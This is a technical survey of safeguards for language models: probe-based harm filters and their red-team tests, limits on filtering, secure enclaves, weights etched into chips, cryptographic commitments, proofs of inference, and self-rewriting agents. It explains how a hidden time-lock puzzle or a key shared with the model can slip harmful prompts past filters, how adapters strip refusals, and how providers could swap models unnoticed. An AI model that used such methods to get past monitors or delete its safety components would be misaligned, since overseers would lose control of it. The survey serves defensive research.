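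If the probe's score is above a threshold, a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the text. The system then combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. This works better than combining two separate classifiers because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

The researchers paid outside testers to attack each version with eight questions about weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

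| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Computing cost, first design = 100 | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The figures in the last row come from the system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues measured its refusals in a month-long shadow deployment that began on 1 December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic but did not act on the scores. Out of a million queries, it would have sent about 55,000 to the second stage and refused about 500. Anthropic estimates that using the system to guard Claude Opus 4 traffic would require roughly 1 percent more computation.

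The low cost and refusal rate are well supported, but the improvement in security is less certain. At the first design's rate, testers would have expected to find three or four high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, but about one time in nine they would have found one or none by chance. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding an attack that worked on all eight questions. They had also found no such attack on the version with two classifiers, but experts outside the paid programme later found one, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

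### Fine-tuning on the provider's machines

A provider that offers fine-tuning lets customers change the model but can still control each step. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026) lists several methods for doing so. SEAL selects the training examples, Safe LoRA restricts what an adapter can change, and PEFTGuard inspects finished adapters for malicious changes.

Safe LoRA keeps weight changes within a subspace, a limited set of directions that should preserve safety. Suppose training would move two weights by (3, 4), and only the direction (1, 0) is safe. The provider can keep the safe part, (3, 0), and discard the rest, which might include something useful that the model learned from the customer's data.

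Tests run before the customer gets access may miss a tuned model that misbehaves only when the prompt contains a secret phrase, which is one reason to also inspect the adapter's weights. Casper and colleagues note that several studies have weakened models through commercial fine-tuning services, so providers have good reason to use more than one of these checks.

After deployment, the provider's filters still check every answer. The customer's training cannot change the filters' weights, but it can change their inputs. A probe depends on the guarded model's activations, and fine-tuning may shift these until the old W no longer detects harm, much as training an earlier layer disabled the frozen unit in the toy example. Anthropic argues that attackers find it harder to manipulate a model's activations than its final output, but that argument is about prompts, not training. Providers should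 probably retrain their probes, or at least recheck them, for every tuned model. The separate text classifier doesn't have this problem, although a customer could still try to train the model to disguise its answers.

### What a fast filter cannot guarantee

Even a filter that nobody can touch may let harmful requests through. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models, no efficient filter can tell every harmful prompt from an innocent one. Their main theorem makes three assumptions:

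- The filter runs much faster than the model and does not have full access to its weights. Ball and colleagues consider this realistic, because a filter as powerful as the model could replace it and would raise the same safety questions.
- Innocent prompts are varied enough that an attacker can hide random-looking information in the choice of words.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that take a set amount of time to solve, even with many processors.

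The standard puzzle starts with two secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes only their product, n. To solve it, one takes a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. The result is

r^(2^t) mod n.

Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't speed up the calculation. But anyone who knows p and q can first replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

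For example, let p = 3, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 5. Then n = 33, and the five squarings give 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. The creator of the puzzle divides 2⁵ = 32 by 2 × 10 = 20, gets a remainder of 12, and computes 2¹² mod 33, which is also 4. With t at one billion, the solver would need a billion squarings, while the creator's exponent would still be below 20. (A real puzzle uses primes so large that nobody can work them out from n.)

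In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits. Language models use random bits to choose among likely next words, so the attacker can use these bits to generate an ordinary-looking prompt. The target model recovers the bits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that doesn't have time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

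Ball and colleagues also prove that giving the filter more time may not help if the model cooperates with the attacker. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, or if the attacker uses a public key and the model holds the matching private key, no filter that runs in polynomial time, the field's usual definition of feasible computation, can recognise the harmful prompts. These proofs do not need time-lock puzzles, only more common cryptographic assumptions.

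Another theorem covers filters that read the model's answers as well as its prompts. Even a filter with more computing time than the model can miss harmful answers, but only if the harm is hard to recognise. The paper's example is a complicated business plan that quietly recommends excluding certain clients. Ball and colleagues point out that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem gives little reason to think a filter must miss a plainly written recipe for a weapon.

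These theorems all show that a model with the required behaviour can exist, not that current chat models behave this way. Someone would have to build a model that looks for hidden puzzles in its prompts. Ball and colleagues concede that the example may be contrived, but argue that supposedly artificial weaknesses in cryptography have often turned out to matter. In 2016, for instance, an attacker stole over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had seemed like a theoretical edge case.

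This is a good reason not to rely on a filter alone when running a model from an untrusted source. It is less worrying for a provider that filters a model it trained itself, and it does not show how many real attacks a filter would stop. The results also do not rule out filters that read activations. If a model has to decrypt a request before acting on it, the decrypted request must exist somewhere inside the model, where a probe might detect it.

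Ball and colleagues prove that no filter can be both fast and reliable for every possible model. They draw the broader conclusion that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. But an imperfect filter can still be useful, and Anthropic's system makes attacks take much more time and resources, even if a few still get through.

### When the user has the weights

An external filter offers no protection against someone who has the weights, because they can run the model without it. Casper and colleagues therefore leave output filters off their list of safeguards with distinct uses for open-weight models. A developer can still publish a filter with the weights to help people who want one, but can't make anyone else use it.

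A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor use, block abusive customers or withdraw the model if it is faulty. In April 2025, after outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues were writing. They suggest studying staged releases, in which developers offer limited access first and can change their plans before publishing the weights.

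Developers can use secure enclaves to try to keep some control over a model on a machine that the user owns. An enclave is a protected region of a processor that even the operating system should be unable to read or change. A developer can check the enclave before sending it any weights by using attestation, a signed statement of what the hardware has loaded.

The enclave has to contain something the model needs. If it held only a filter, the user could run the rest of the model without it, just as an attacker can delete a frozen layer the model doesn't need. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes two designs that avoid this. DistilLock keeps an entire model inside an enclave on the user's device, where it can be used to train a smaller model without revealing its weights. TBNet splits a model into two branches, one inside the enclave and one outside. Signals can pass from the outside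 branch to the protected one at each layer, but not back.

### Splitting the work

Running a whole language model in an enclave on an ordinary processor is slow. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) explains that these enclaves multiply matrices far more slowly than a graphics processor (GPU) and take extra time to move data in and out of protected memory. Many designs therefore keep the sensitive parts in the enclave and send the heaviest calculations to a GPU that the user can observe.

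A common way to multiply a signal x by a matrix W on the GPU without revealing x is for the enclave to add a random mask r and send x + r. The GPU returns (x + r)W, and the enclave subtracts rW, which it computed beforehand, to get xW. With x = 3, r = 5 and W = 2, the GPU receives 8 and returns 16, and the enclave subtracts 10 to get 6. The user can observe the 8 but cannot work out x without knowing r.

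This hides the signal but not the weights W. Some designs therefore also disguise W before sending it to the GPU. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* breaks one such scheme, ArrowCloak, by using mathematical structure that remains in the disguised weights.

Nayan, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *SecureInfer*, put the parts they considered most vulnerable to theft in an Intel enclave, including the attention projections, feed-forward blocks and any LoRA adapters. They measured the speed of a small, four-layer version of Llama 2:

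| Where the model runs | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| GPU only | 17.40 |
| Split between enclave and GPU | 8.44 |
| Ordinary processor, no enclave | 2.23 |
| Enclave only | 1.81 |

The enclave made the ordinary processor only about a fifth slower, so most of the slowdown in the last row comes from not using the GPU. The split version ran at about half the GPU's speed. *Amulet* (2025), another split design, was 2.8 to 4.8 times slower than an unprotected GPU, but 1.5 to 3 times faster than earlier split designs.

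*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) tested Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion weights in enclaves on both CPUs and GPUs, and calls enclaves the only practical way to protect a running language model at present. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey, reports that models with 70 billion weights need the enclave to be on the GPU, because CPUs cannot move data from memory fast enough. Data must then be encrypted whenever it travels between the GPU and the rest of the machine, which can slow the system considerably. According to the survey, a system called PipeLLM avoids most of this delay by encrypting data while other calculations run, and gets close to normal speed on models with up to 175 billion weights.

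Speed may therefore become a minor problem. A more serious one is that most of these designs aim to stop people copying a model, while a safeguard also has to keep working when the machine's owner interferes with everything around it. The owner controls the signals that enter the enclave from outside and could make the GPU return altered results. Masking a number doesn't show whether the GPU multiplied it correctly, so the enclave would need a separate check. Nayan and colleagues expect their defences to help against people who fine-tune a model for another purpose, but tested them only against attempts to copy it.

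They also assume that the attacker cannot break into the enclave. Researchers showed in 2025 that someone with physical access to a computer can defeat current enclaves by attaching inexpensive equipment to the computer's memory. This matters here because the enclave is meant to keep out the computer's owner, who has physical access.

A single break-in may also end the protection everywhere. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) points out that an enclave protects the place where a model runs, not the model file, so a complete copy will work anywhere. The paper proposes building a lock into the model as well, so that the model works properly only for authorised users. It notes that ordinary fine-tuning can easily overwrite existing locks of this kind, which is the problem that separation was supposed to solve.

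### Weights built into a chip

A manufacturer can also build the weights into the hardware. In February 2026, the Toronto company Taalas announced HC1, a chip with Llama 3.1 8B built into its circuits. Bajic reports in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that it generates about 17,000 tokens per second per user, nearly ten times faster than other hardware. Taalas designed the chip for speed and low cost, not safety, but of the designs described here, it comes closest to making weights physically impossible to change.

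The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) describes chips that store a model's weights in read-only memory. Manufacturing fixes the memory's contents, and no program can rewrite them. A single transistor can store a four-bit weight and do the multiplication for it. To install another model, Taalas changes two metal layers in the chip's design and makes new chips, which takes about two months.

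However, HC1 also has rewritable memory, which holds a record of the current conversation and any adapters. Bajic confirms that customers can fine-tune the model with LoRA, so its behaviour can change even though the built-in weights are fixed.

The chip is thus a physical version of the frozen models discussed earlier, and its read-only memory does not stop the kind of small adapter that Lee and colleagues used to remove refusals. An adapter trained on the public version of Llama might work less well on HC1, which rounds its weights to three or six bits, but Taalas supports adapters because they can change what the model does.

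A manufacturer could leave out the adapter memory, or design the chip to accept only adapters signed by the developer. The owner could not then fine-tune the model on that chip, but could still download Llama 3.1 8B and run it on a GPU. For a closed model, the chip would also have to keep people from reading out the weights. Taalas has kept its design details secret, so outsiders cannot yet judge how difficult that would be.

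The technology may soon spread to larger models. Taalas planned to put a frontier model on its next generation of chips in the winter of 2026. AMD completed its purchase of Taalas on 17 November 2026 and intends to include the technology in its plans for future AI chips, according to the Korean reporter 박 (2026), *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*.

Permanent weights also make mistakes harder to fix. If someone finds a way around a hard-wired model's refusals, the developer can replace the chip, add a filter or load an adapter that restores the refusals. Loading an adapter is the quickest way to repair the model itself, but an attacker could also use the memory that holds the adapter to change the model's behaviour.

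## Committing to weights so that changes are detected

A developer who cannot prevent people from changing a model can still make the changes easy to detect, much as a broken seal on a medicine bottle shows that someone has opened it. The developer calculates a short value from the weights and publishes it. Anyone who later receives a copy of the model can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the published value.

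Committing to weights works with any model and doesn't reduce its capability, because it doesn't change the weights. But it helps only if someone checks the weights against the commitment and can act on the result, for instance by refusing to install a file or cancelling a contract.

### Hashes, commitments and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 32 bytes. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A developer who publishes the hash of a model's weights has therefore committed to those exact weights.

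A commitment is binding if the developer cannot later produce different weights that match it, and hiding if it reveals nothing about the weights. A plain hash is binding but not fully hiding. Someone who suspects that a company's secret model is really a renamed open model can hash the open model and compare the result with the company's published hash. To prevent this, the company can hash the weights together with a secret random number. The weights of an open-weight model are already public, so a plain hash is enough, and anyone can recompute it to check them.

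A hash does not show who published it, so the developer can add a digital signature. In RSA, a widely used signature scheme, the developer picks two secret primes and publishes their product n and another number e. With the primes 3 and 11, n is 33, and e could be 3. The developer uses the primes to find a private number d such that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1)(11 − 1) = 20. Here d is 7. To sign a hash of 4, the developer computes 4⁷ mod 33 = 16. Anyone can check the signature by computing 16³ mod 33, which gives back the hash, 4. With primes hundreds of digits long, nobody else can work out d in practice.

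A single hash of the whole file is awkward if someone wants to check only part of it, because they need the entire file to recompute the hash. A Merkle tree solves this. The developer cuts the file into pieces and hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash, the root, is left. With four pieces whose hashes are h₁ to h₄, the root is

H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄)).

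Someone who knows the root and wants to check the third piece hashes it to get h₃. They then need only h₄ and H(h₁, h₂) to recompute the root.

A model with 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 140 GB. Cutting it into 1 GB pieces gives 140 pieces, which is more than 2⁷ = 128 but fewer than 2⁸ = 256, so the tree has a depth of 8. Proving that one piece is unchanged takes the piece itself and eight 32-byte hashes, which total 256 bytes. With 1 MB pieces, the tree has a depth of 18 and the hashes total 576 bytes, but the checker has to download only 1 MB of weights instead of 1 GB.

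### Committing to the safety component alone

A developer can also commit to a safety component and leave the rest of the model trainable. Suppose the component fills 16 neighbouring pieces of the 70-billion-weight model that form a complete branch of the tree. The hash at the top of this branch, four levels below the root, is a commitment to the component, and the developer publishes it once.

Later training changes other pieces, and therefore the root, but the branch hash stays the same as long as the component doesn't change. Whoever did the training publishes the new root and the four hashes (128 bytes in total) that connect the branch to it. A checker can use these to confirm that the new model contains the original component in its original place, without seeing any weights.

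The check covers only the committed file. A program might run a different file, or load the committed one but skip the component. Finding out what ran requires additional methods.

### Signed model files

Developers already use hashes and signatures to protect the files that people download. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that signs and verifies models of any format and size. OpenSSF says signing matters because the team that trains a model is usually not the team that deploys it.

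A developer can sign a model with an ordinary key pair, a certificate or Sigstore, a service that ties each signature to an identity such as an email address. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, Sigstore also records every signing in a public log. The log should help a company notice if someone signs a model in its name. IBM publishes Sigstore signatures for its Granite models, and users can run a command that checks the downloaded files against the signature and IBM's identity.

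A valid signature shows that whoever controls the signing identity signed exactly these files, not that the model is safe. Sharif notes in an Internet Engineering Task Force draft that Sigstore signs stored model files but does not cover the model's outputs or the origin of its training data. The check on the base weights also succeeds even if a program loads an adapter from somewhere else. Someone who fine-tunes a signed model gets an unsigned one that runs just as well.

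### Proving which weights produced an answer

People who use a model over the internet never receive its weights, so they can't hash them. The provider could publish a commitment to one model and answer with another. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists several ways a provider could save money by doing this, including using a smaller model when demand is high and rounding the weights more coarsely. A provider could also serve a copy that no longer refuses dangerous requests.

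Zero-knowledge proofs can rule this out. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, describe the usual arrangement. The provider publishes the model's architecture A and a commitment Com(W) to its secret weights W. For a prompt x, it returns an answer y and a proof π. The customer then runs

Verify(A, x, y, Com(W), π),

which should accept only if weights that match the commitment produce y from x. The proof is called zero-knowledge because it reveals nothing else about the weights.

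Such a proof has to make an enormous calculation easy to check. Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a long sum. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how the sumcheck protocol reduces checking a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds. A small example is the sum of f(a, b) = 2a + b + 3ab over the four cases where a and b are each 0 or 1. The values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the provider claims a total of 9.

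1. The provider adds up the cases for b and sends what remains as a formula in a, g(a) = 7a + 1. The customer checks that g(0) + g(1) = 1 + 8 = 9.
2. The customer picks a random value for a, say 5, and computes g(5) = 36.
3. The provider sends the formula for f(5, b), which is h(b) = 16b + 10. The customer checks that h(0) + h(1) = 10 + 26 = 36.
4. The customer picks a random value for b, say 3, and checks that f(5, 3) and h(3) are both 58.

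If the provider had claimed a total of 10, it would have needed a false formula in step 1, such as 8a + 1. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the false formula would almost certainly give the wrong value at a random a, and the provider would have to keep lying until the final check failed. In a real proof, that check uses values from the committed weights, which ties the answer to them. For operations that are not simple arithmetic, the proof uses a table of all valid inputs and outputs, and the provider proves each pair it used is in the table.

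Producing these proofs used to be very slow. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 803 seconds to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-weight model. Researchers have tested two of its successors, zkGPT and DeepProve, on small models with ordinary processors. In November 2026, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reported proofs for models with about 32 billion weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve the same month. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve can handle Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token.

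| System | Model | Weights | Proving time per token | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 0.12 billion | 0.68 s | CPU server |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 0.12 billion | 0.34–0.47 s | CPU server |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 0.27 billion | 0.69–0.94 s | CPU server |
| zkLLM | 13B model | 13 billion | 0.39 s | one A100 GPU |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 0.023 s | one RTX PRO 6000 GPU |
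| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 0.009 s | one H100 GPU |

Sable's proofs cover every token of a reply but are not zero-knowledge, so they suit open-weight models. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only the token that follows a stretch of text. Its speed figure comes from proving 24 requests together. Short requests take longer to prove per token. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured DeepProve on 16-token inputs, and proving took 104 seconds for the smallest GPT-2 and 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large.

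Proving an answer still takes far more computation than producing it. Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model, and Pogorelec gives FlashProve's overhead as 72 to 94 times. However, Gong and colleagues note that a provider can wait to prove an answer until an auditor selects it. At an overhead of 72 times, proving one answer in a thousand would add about 7 percent to the provider's computation. If a provider had swapped the model in 1 percent of its answers, an audit of 1,000 random answers would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of missing every swap. The audit works only if the provider does not know in advance which answers the auditor will choose.

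The proved model may also differ slightly from the one a provider normally serves, because proofs work with whole numbers, while models usually run on floating-point numbers, whose rounding can vary between machines. Solberg found that the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions. Song avoids the conversion by checking randomly chosen parts of the ordinary calculation, within a tolerance for rounding. With the default thresholds, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in a category and still pass. Those thresholds are strict enough to catch a swapped model, but a provider could remove a small safety component unnoticed unless the verifier checked it every time.

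A valid proof also doesn't show that the committed weights are any good. Gong and colleagues show that a provider can hide a small model inside a much larger one by filling the rest with weights that do almost nothing. The proofs remain valid because the provider committed to those weights from the start. A provider could commit to a useless safety component in the same way, so someone trustworthy has to test the committed model.

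### Attestation by hardware

Attestation requires much less computation to check which weights a provider has loaded. A chip with a secure enclave hashes the code it loads and signs the result with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. If that code hashes the weights, a customer who trusts the code can also trust the reported hash. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes a frozen base model and its adapter once at startup and uses the result in every later attestation.

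The customer has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and attackers with physical access have already broken current enclaves. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) notes that ordinary attestation certifies the installed software but not what the device then computes. It describes an extension called proof of execution, in which the hardware monitors a chosen function and signs the output only if nobody interferes with the run.

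Hardware can also act on a failed check. *AttestLLM* (2025) uses an enclave on the user's device to inspect randomly chosen layers for a watermark and resets the device if the watermark is missing. Anthropic has suggested that its model-loading software might one day require a signature from a safety classifier before running a model. Either design can stop a changed model from running as well as detect the change, but only on machines with the protected hardware.

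### Linking a commitment to test results

A commitment to a safety component stays valid even if training elsewhere in the model has made the component useless, as happened in the freezing experiments. A more useful commitment would cover the whole system, including adapters, filters and the program that connects them. It would also come with test results for that exact version. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes something close to this for secret weights. An auditing program tests the model inside protected hardware and certifies its score, for example on resistance to planted instructions. When the model is later used, the server reports the hash of the loaded weights, and the customer can match it to the certified score.

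Cryptography may eventually do the same without trusted hardware. Xia and colleagues describe proofs that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving the parts of the calculation it covers took 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for 512 tokens, on models with 125 million to 13 billion weights. An auditor could in principle use harmful requests as inputs to measure how strongly the model favours refusing them. Each round of training would require a new commitment and new tests, and the result would still depend on how well the auditor chose the requests.

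### Whom a commitment binds

Commitments are most useful when a provider has to satisfy someone else. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that outside evaluators could use FlashProve to confirm that the model in service is the one they tested, and that regulators could check that a provider's chips are running approved models. Anthropic also suggests using such proofs to verify limits on the pace of AI development. But a treaty partner would need more than proofs of individual answers, because a provider could run another model on undeclared machines without ever offering a proof for it.

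The provider of a fine-tuning service can use a commitment to show customers and auditors that training did not change the protected part. It can also prove that it carried out the training correctly, but this is slow. *VeriLoRA* (2025) took 249 seconds to prove one step of adapter training on a single example for a 13-billion-weight model. At that rate, a thousand steps would take almost three days. A well-meaning developer can catch a training script that accidentally changed a frozen layer just by comparing hashes, but needs a safety test to find out whether the model refuses harmful requests.

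A commitment can't stop an attacker from running an altered copy privately. The attacker knows that the weights have changed and has no reason to show anyone a proof. Signatures can still protect other people from installing the altered model by mistake.

These checks could also apply to an AI system that edits its own weights, if the system can't tamper with the published hash or the program that checks the weights against it, and if someone can stop the system when the hashes differ. A system that can edit the checking program or move its work to another machine is in much the same position as the attacker with a private copy.

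## Systems that rewrite themselves and the parts they should keep

An AI system that can rewrite its own code could delete its safety component, just as an outside attacker could. Whether it would do so depends on how it chooses among possible rewrites. Theorists have worked out conditions under which an agent would keep its own goal unchanged. Engineers have since built systems that rewrite part of their own code, which give some evidence about what such systems keep.

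### Why an agent might protect its goal

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, and that almost all of them will protect their goals from modification. He called these "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless a designer explicitly counteracts them. He treated a goal as a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. He reasoned that a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future versions still work towards it. An agent that aims to cure malaria, for example, would expect fewer cures if it changed itself to care only about chess. Omohundro allowed that some exceptional systems would want to change their utility functions.

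Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and looked for cases where it fails. In their model, each action combines a move in the outside world with a choice of the utility function uₜ₊₁ that the agent will have at the next step. The agent can keep its current function by choosing uₜ₊₁ = uₜ. It adds up expected utility over all future steps, weighting each step γ times as much as the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1.

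The paper defines three kinds of agent that differ in how they value an action. In the table, E is the expected value, V is the value of everything that follows, π is the agent's current rule for choosing actions, and πₜ₊₁ is the rule it will follow after the modification.

| Agent | Value of an action | How it judges the future |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[uₜ₊₁ + γV(π)] | By whatever utility function it will have at the time |
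| Ignorant | E[uₜ + γV(π)] | By its present utility function, assuming that modifications will not affect its later choices |
| Realistic | E[uₜ + γV(πₜ₊₁)] | By its present utility function, taking into account how modifications will affect its later choices |

Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug in the interface lets the agent replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent makes the same good move now whether or not it replaces the function. After that, it earns an average of 0.6 per step if it is still trying to win and 0.1 if it has stopped trying.

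| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of switching to "always 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6 | 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent switches its utility function and then has no reason to play well. In the worst case, according to the paper, such an agent cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score and may be hard to stop. The ignorant agent sees no difference between the options, so it might switch by accident. The realistic agent keeps its utility function because it foresees that it would play badly after switching and counts this as a loss.

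Everitt and colleagues prove in general that an agent has no incentive to change its utility function if it judges future outcomes by its present one and foresees the effects of the modification. Hibbard had proved something similar in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but for an agent that modifies itself only when it strictly gains by doing so. The later theorem also covers cases where options are equally good. Whichever one the agent picks, its later actions will still be the best ones by its original utility function. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code, and the designer does not have to add a penalty for self-modification.

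The theorem applies to an agent that always finds the best action and knows exactly how each action would modify it. Its guarantee covers only the utility function, not the information the function receives. Everitt and colleagues note that the realistic chess agent might still reprogram the chessboard to report wins that never happened.

The theorem also does not protect a separate safety component, such as a filter, unless the utility function already gives enough weight to the harm the component prevents.

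### The Gödel machine

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a design for a program that judges its own rewrites in this way. His Gödel machine, described in *Gödel Machines*, can rewrite any part of its code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It works as follows:

1. The original software contains a problem solver, a utility function and a proof searcher. It also contains axioms that describe the hardware, the software itself and whatever the designer knows about the environment.
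2. The proof searcher works through possible pairs of a proof and a program. It looks for a proof that running the program now would give higher expected utility than continuing to search.
3. When it finds a valid proof, it hands control to the program, which carries out the rewrite.

The comparison in step 2 stops the machine from accepting the first improvement it finds if waiting for a better rewrite would give higher expected utility, because the proof then fails.

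According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), a rewrite in this design can change everything except the memory that the hardware reserves for the clock and incoming data. Schmidhuber notes in *2006* (2007), an essay on the history of AI, that a rewrite may even destroy the proof searcher. The machine can also replace its utility function, but only after proving that the replacement is useful according to the current one. A safety component would therefore last until the machine proved that removing it was useful according to its current utility function.

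Nobody has made this practical for a modern AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes to such a system are beneficial. For example, whether a new tool for running tests helps a coding agent depends on how the agent's language model was trained and on the tasks the agent is given.

### Trusting a successor

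In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a problem, now known as the Löbian obstacle, that even an agent good at finding proofs faces when it builds a successor. Suppose an agent acts only after proving, in some formal system T, that the action is safe, and it is building a more capable successor that follows the same rule. The agent can't check all the successor's actions in advance, because the successor will probably think of actions that the agent has not. It therefore needs a general argument that any action T proves safe really is safe.

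Let □P mean "T proves P". For every statement P of the form "this action is safe", the agent needs T to prove □P → P. But Löb's theorem shows that T can prove □P → P only if it can already prove P. The proof is short:

1. Assume that T proves □P → P. Using Gödel's method for building self-referential sentences, construct a sentence L that T can show is equivalent to □L → P.
2. If T had a proof of L, it would also have a proof of □L → P and a proof of □L. Together, these would give a proof of P. T can formalise this argument, so it proves □L → □P.
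3. Combining this with the assumption, T proves □L → P.
4. This statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and therefore also □L.
5. From steps 3 and 4, T proves P.

If T could prove in general that its own safety proofs are correct, it would therefore prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. The agent can avoid this by giving its successor a weaker formal system that T can prove sound, but the successor then has to give its own successor a still weaker one. If T₃ can prove T₂ sound, and T₂ can prove T₁ sound, an agent that starts with T₃ can approve only two generations of successors in this way.

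Researchers have proposed several ways around the obstacle. One of them, parametric polymorphism, limits the agent's goal to keeping the world safe for at least κ steps, as a comment on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* explains. The agent can then keep approving successors of the same kind. It believes that these successors might become inconsistent after step κ, but its goal gives no weight to what happens then, which is uncomfortable for a safety guarantee. *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) suggests that an agent could instead prove that safety proofs will exist in the future, without proving safety directly.

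Another reply is that real agents will mostly reason with probabilities, and Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this with agents that maximise expected utility. It studies updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in. The paper proves that such an agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification, provided that outcomes depend only on the agent's outward behaviour.

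However, the agent in this proof chooses all its future actions in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a later version whose choices it cannot predict. For an agent that chooses one action at a time, the first proof must also assume that the agent's separate choices fit together well. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and offer their results as preliminary sketches. The theorems also show only that the agent won't strictly prefer to modify itself, so an indifferent agent might still do so.

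A commenter on *Seeking collaborators*, a post about this line of research, doubts that this problem has to be solved first and would rather assume that part of the learning algorithm stays fixed while the rest becomes very capable. Existing self-rewriting systems take roughly this approach.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) replaces proofs with tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues started with a simple coding agent, a Python program that gives a language model instructions and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Researchers call such a program a harness. The system keeps an archive of versions of the agent and repeats three steps:

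1. It picks a version from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. That version reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it.
3. The new version attempts a set of coding tasks. It enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The agent can change its instructions, tools and way of working, but not the weights of the language model, the rules for managing the archive or how the system picks parents. The researchers also set time limits and ran everything in sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can affect.

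After 80 rounds, the best version of the agent solved 50.0 percent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20.0 percent for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Among other changes, the agent learned to edit part of a file without rewriting all of it, and to attempt a problem several times and pick the best solution. The improvements still helped with a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where the original agent scored 19.0 percent and the improved one 59.5 percent.

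The DGM reliably preserves one ability, editing code, because step 3 discards any version that loses it. It has no similar test for safety. The researchers warn that if the benchmarks leave out properties such as safety, the loop could make misalignment worse over successive generations.

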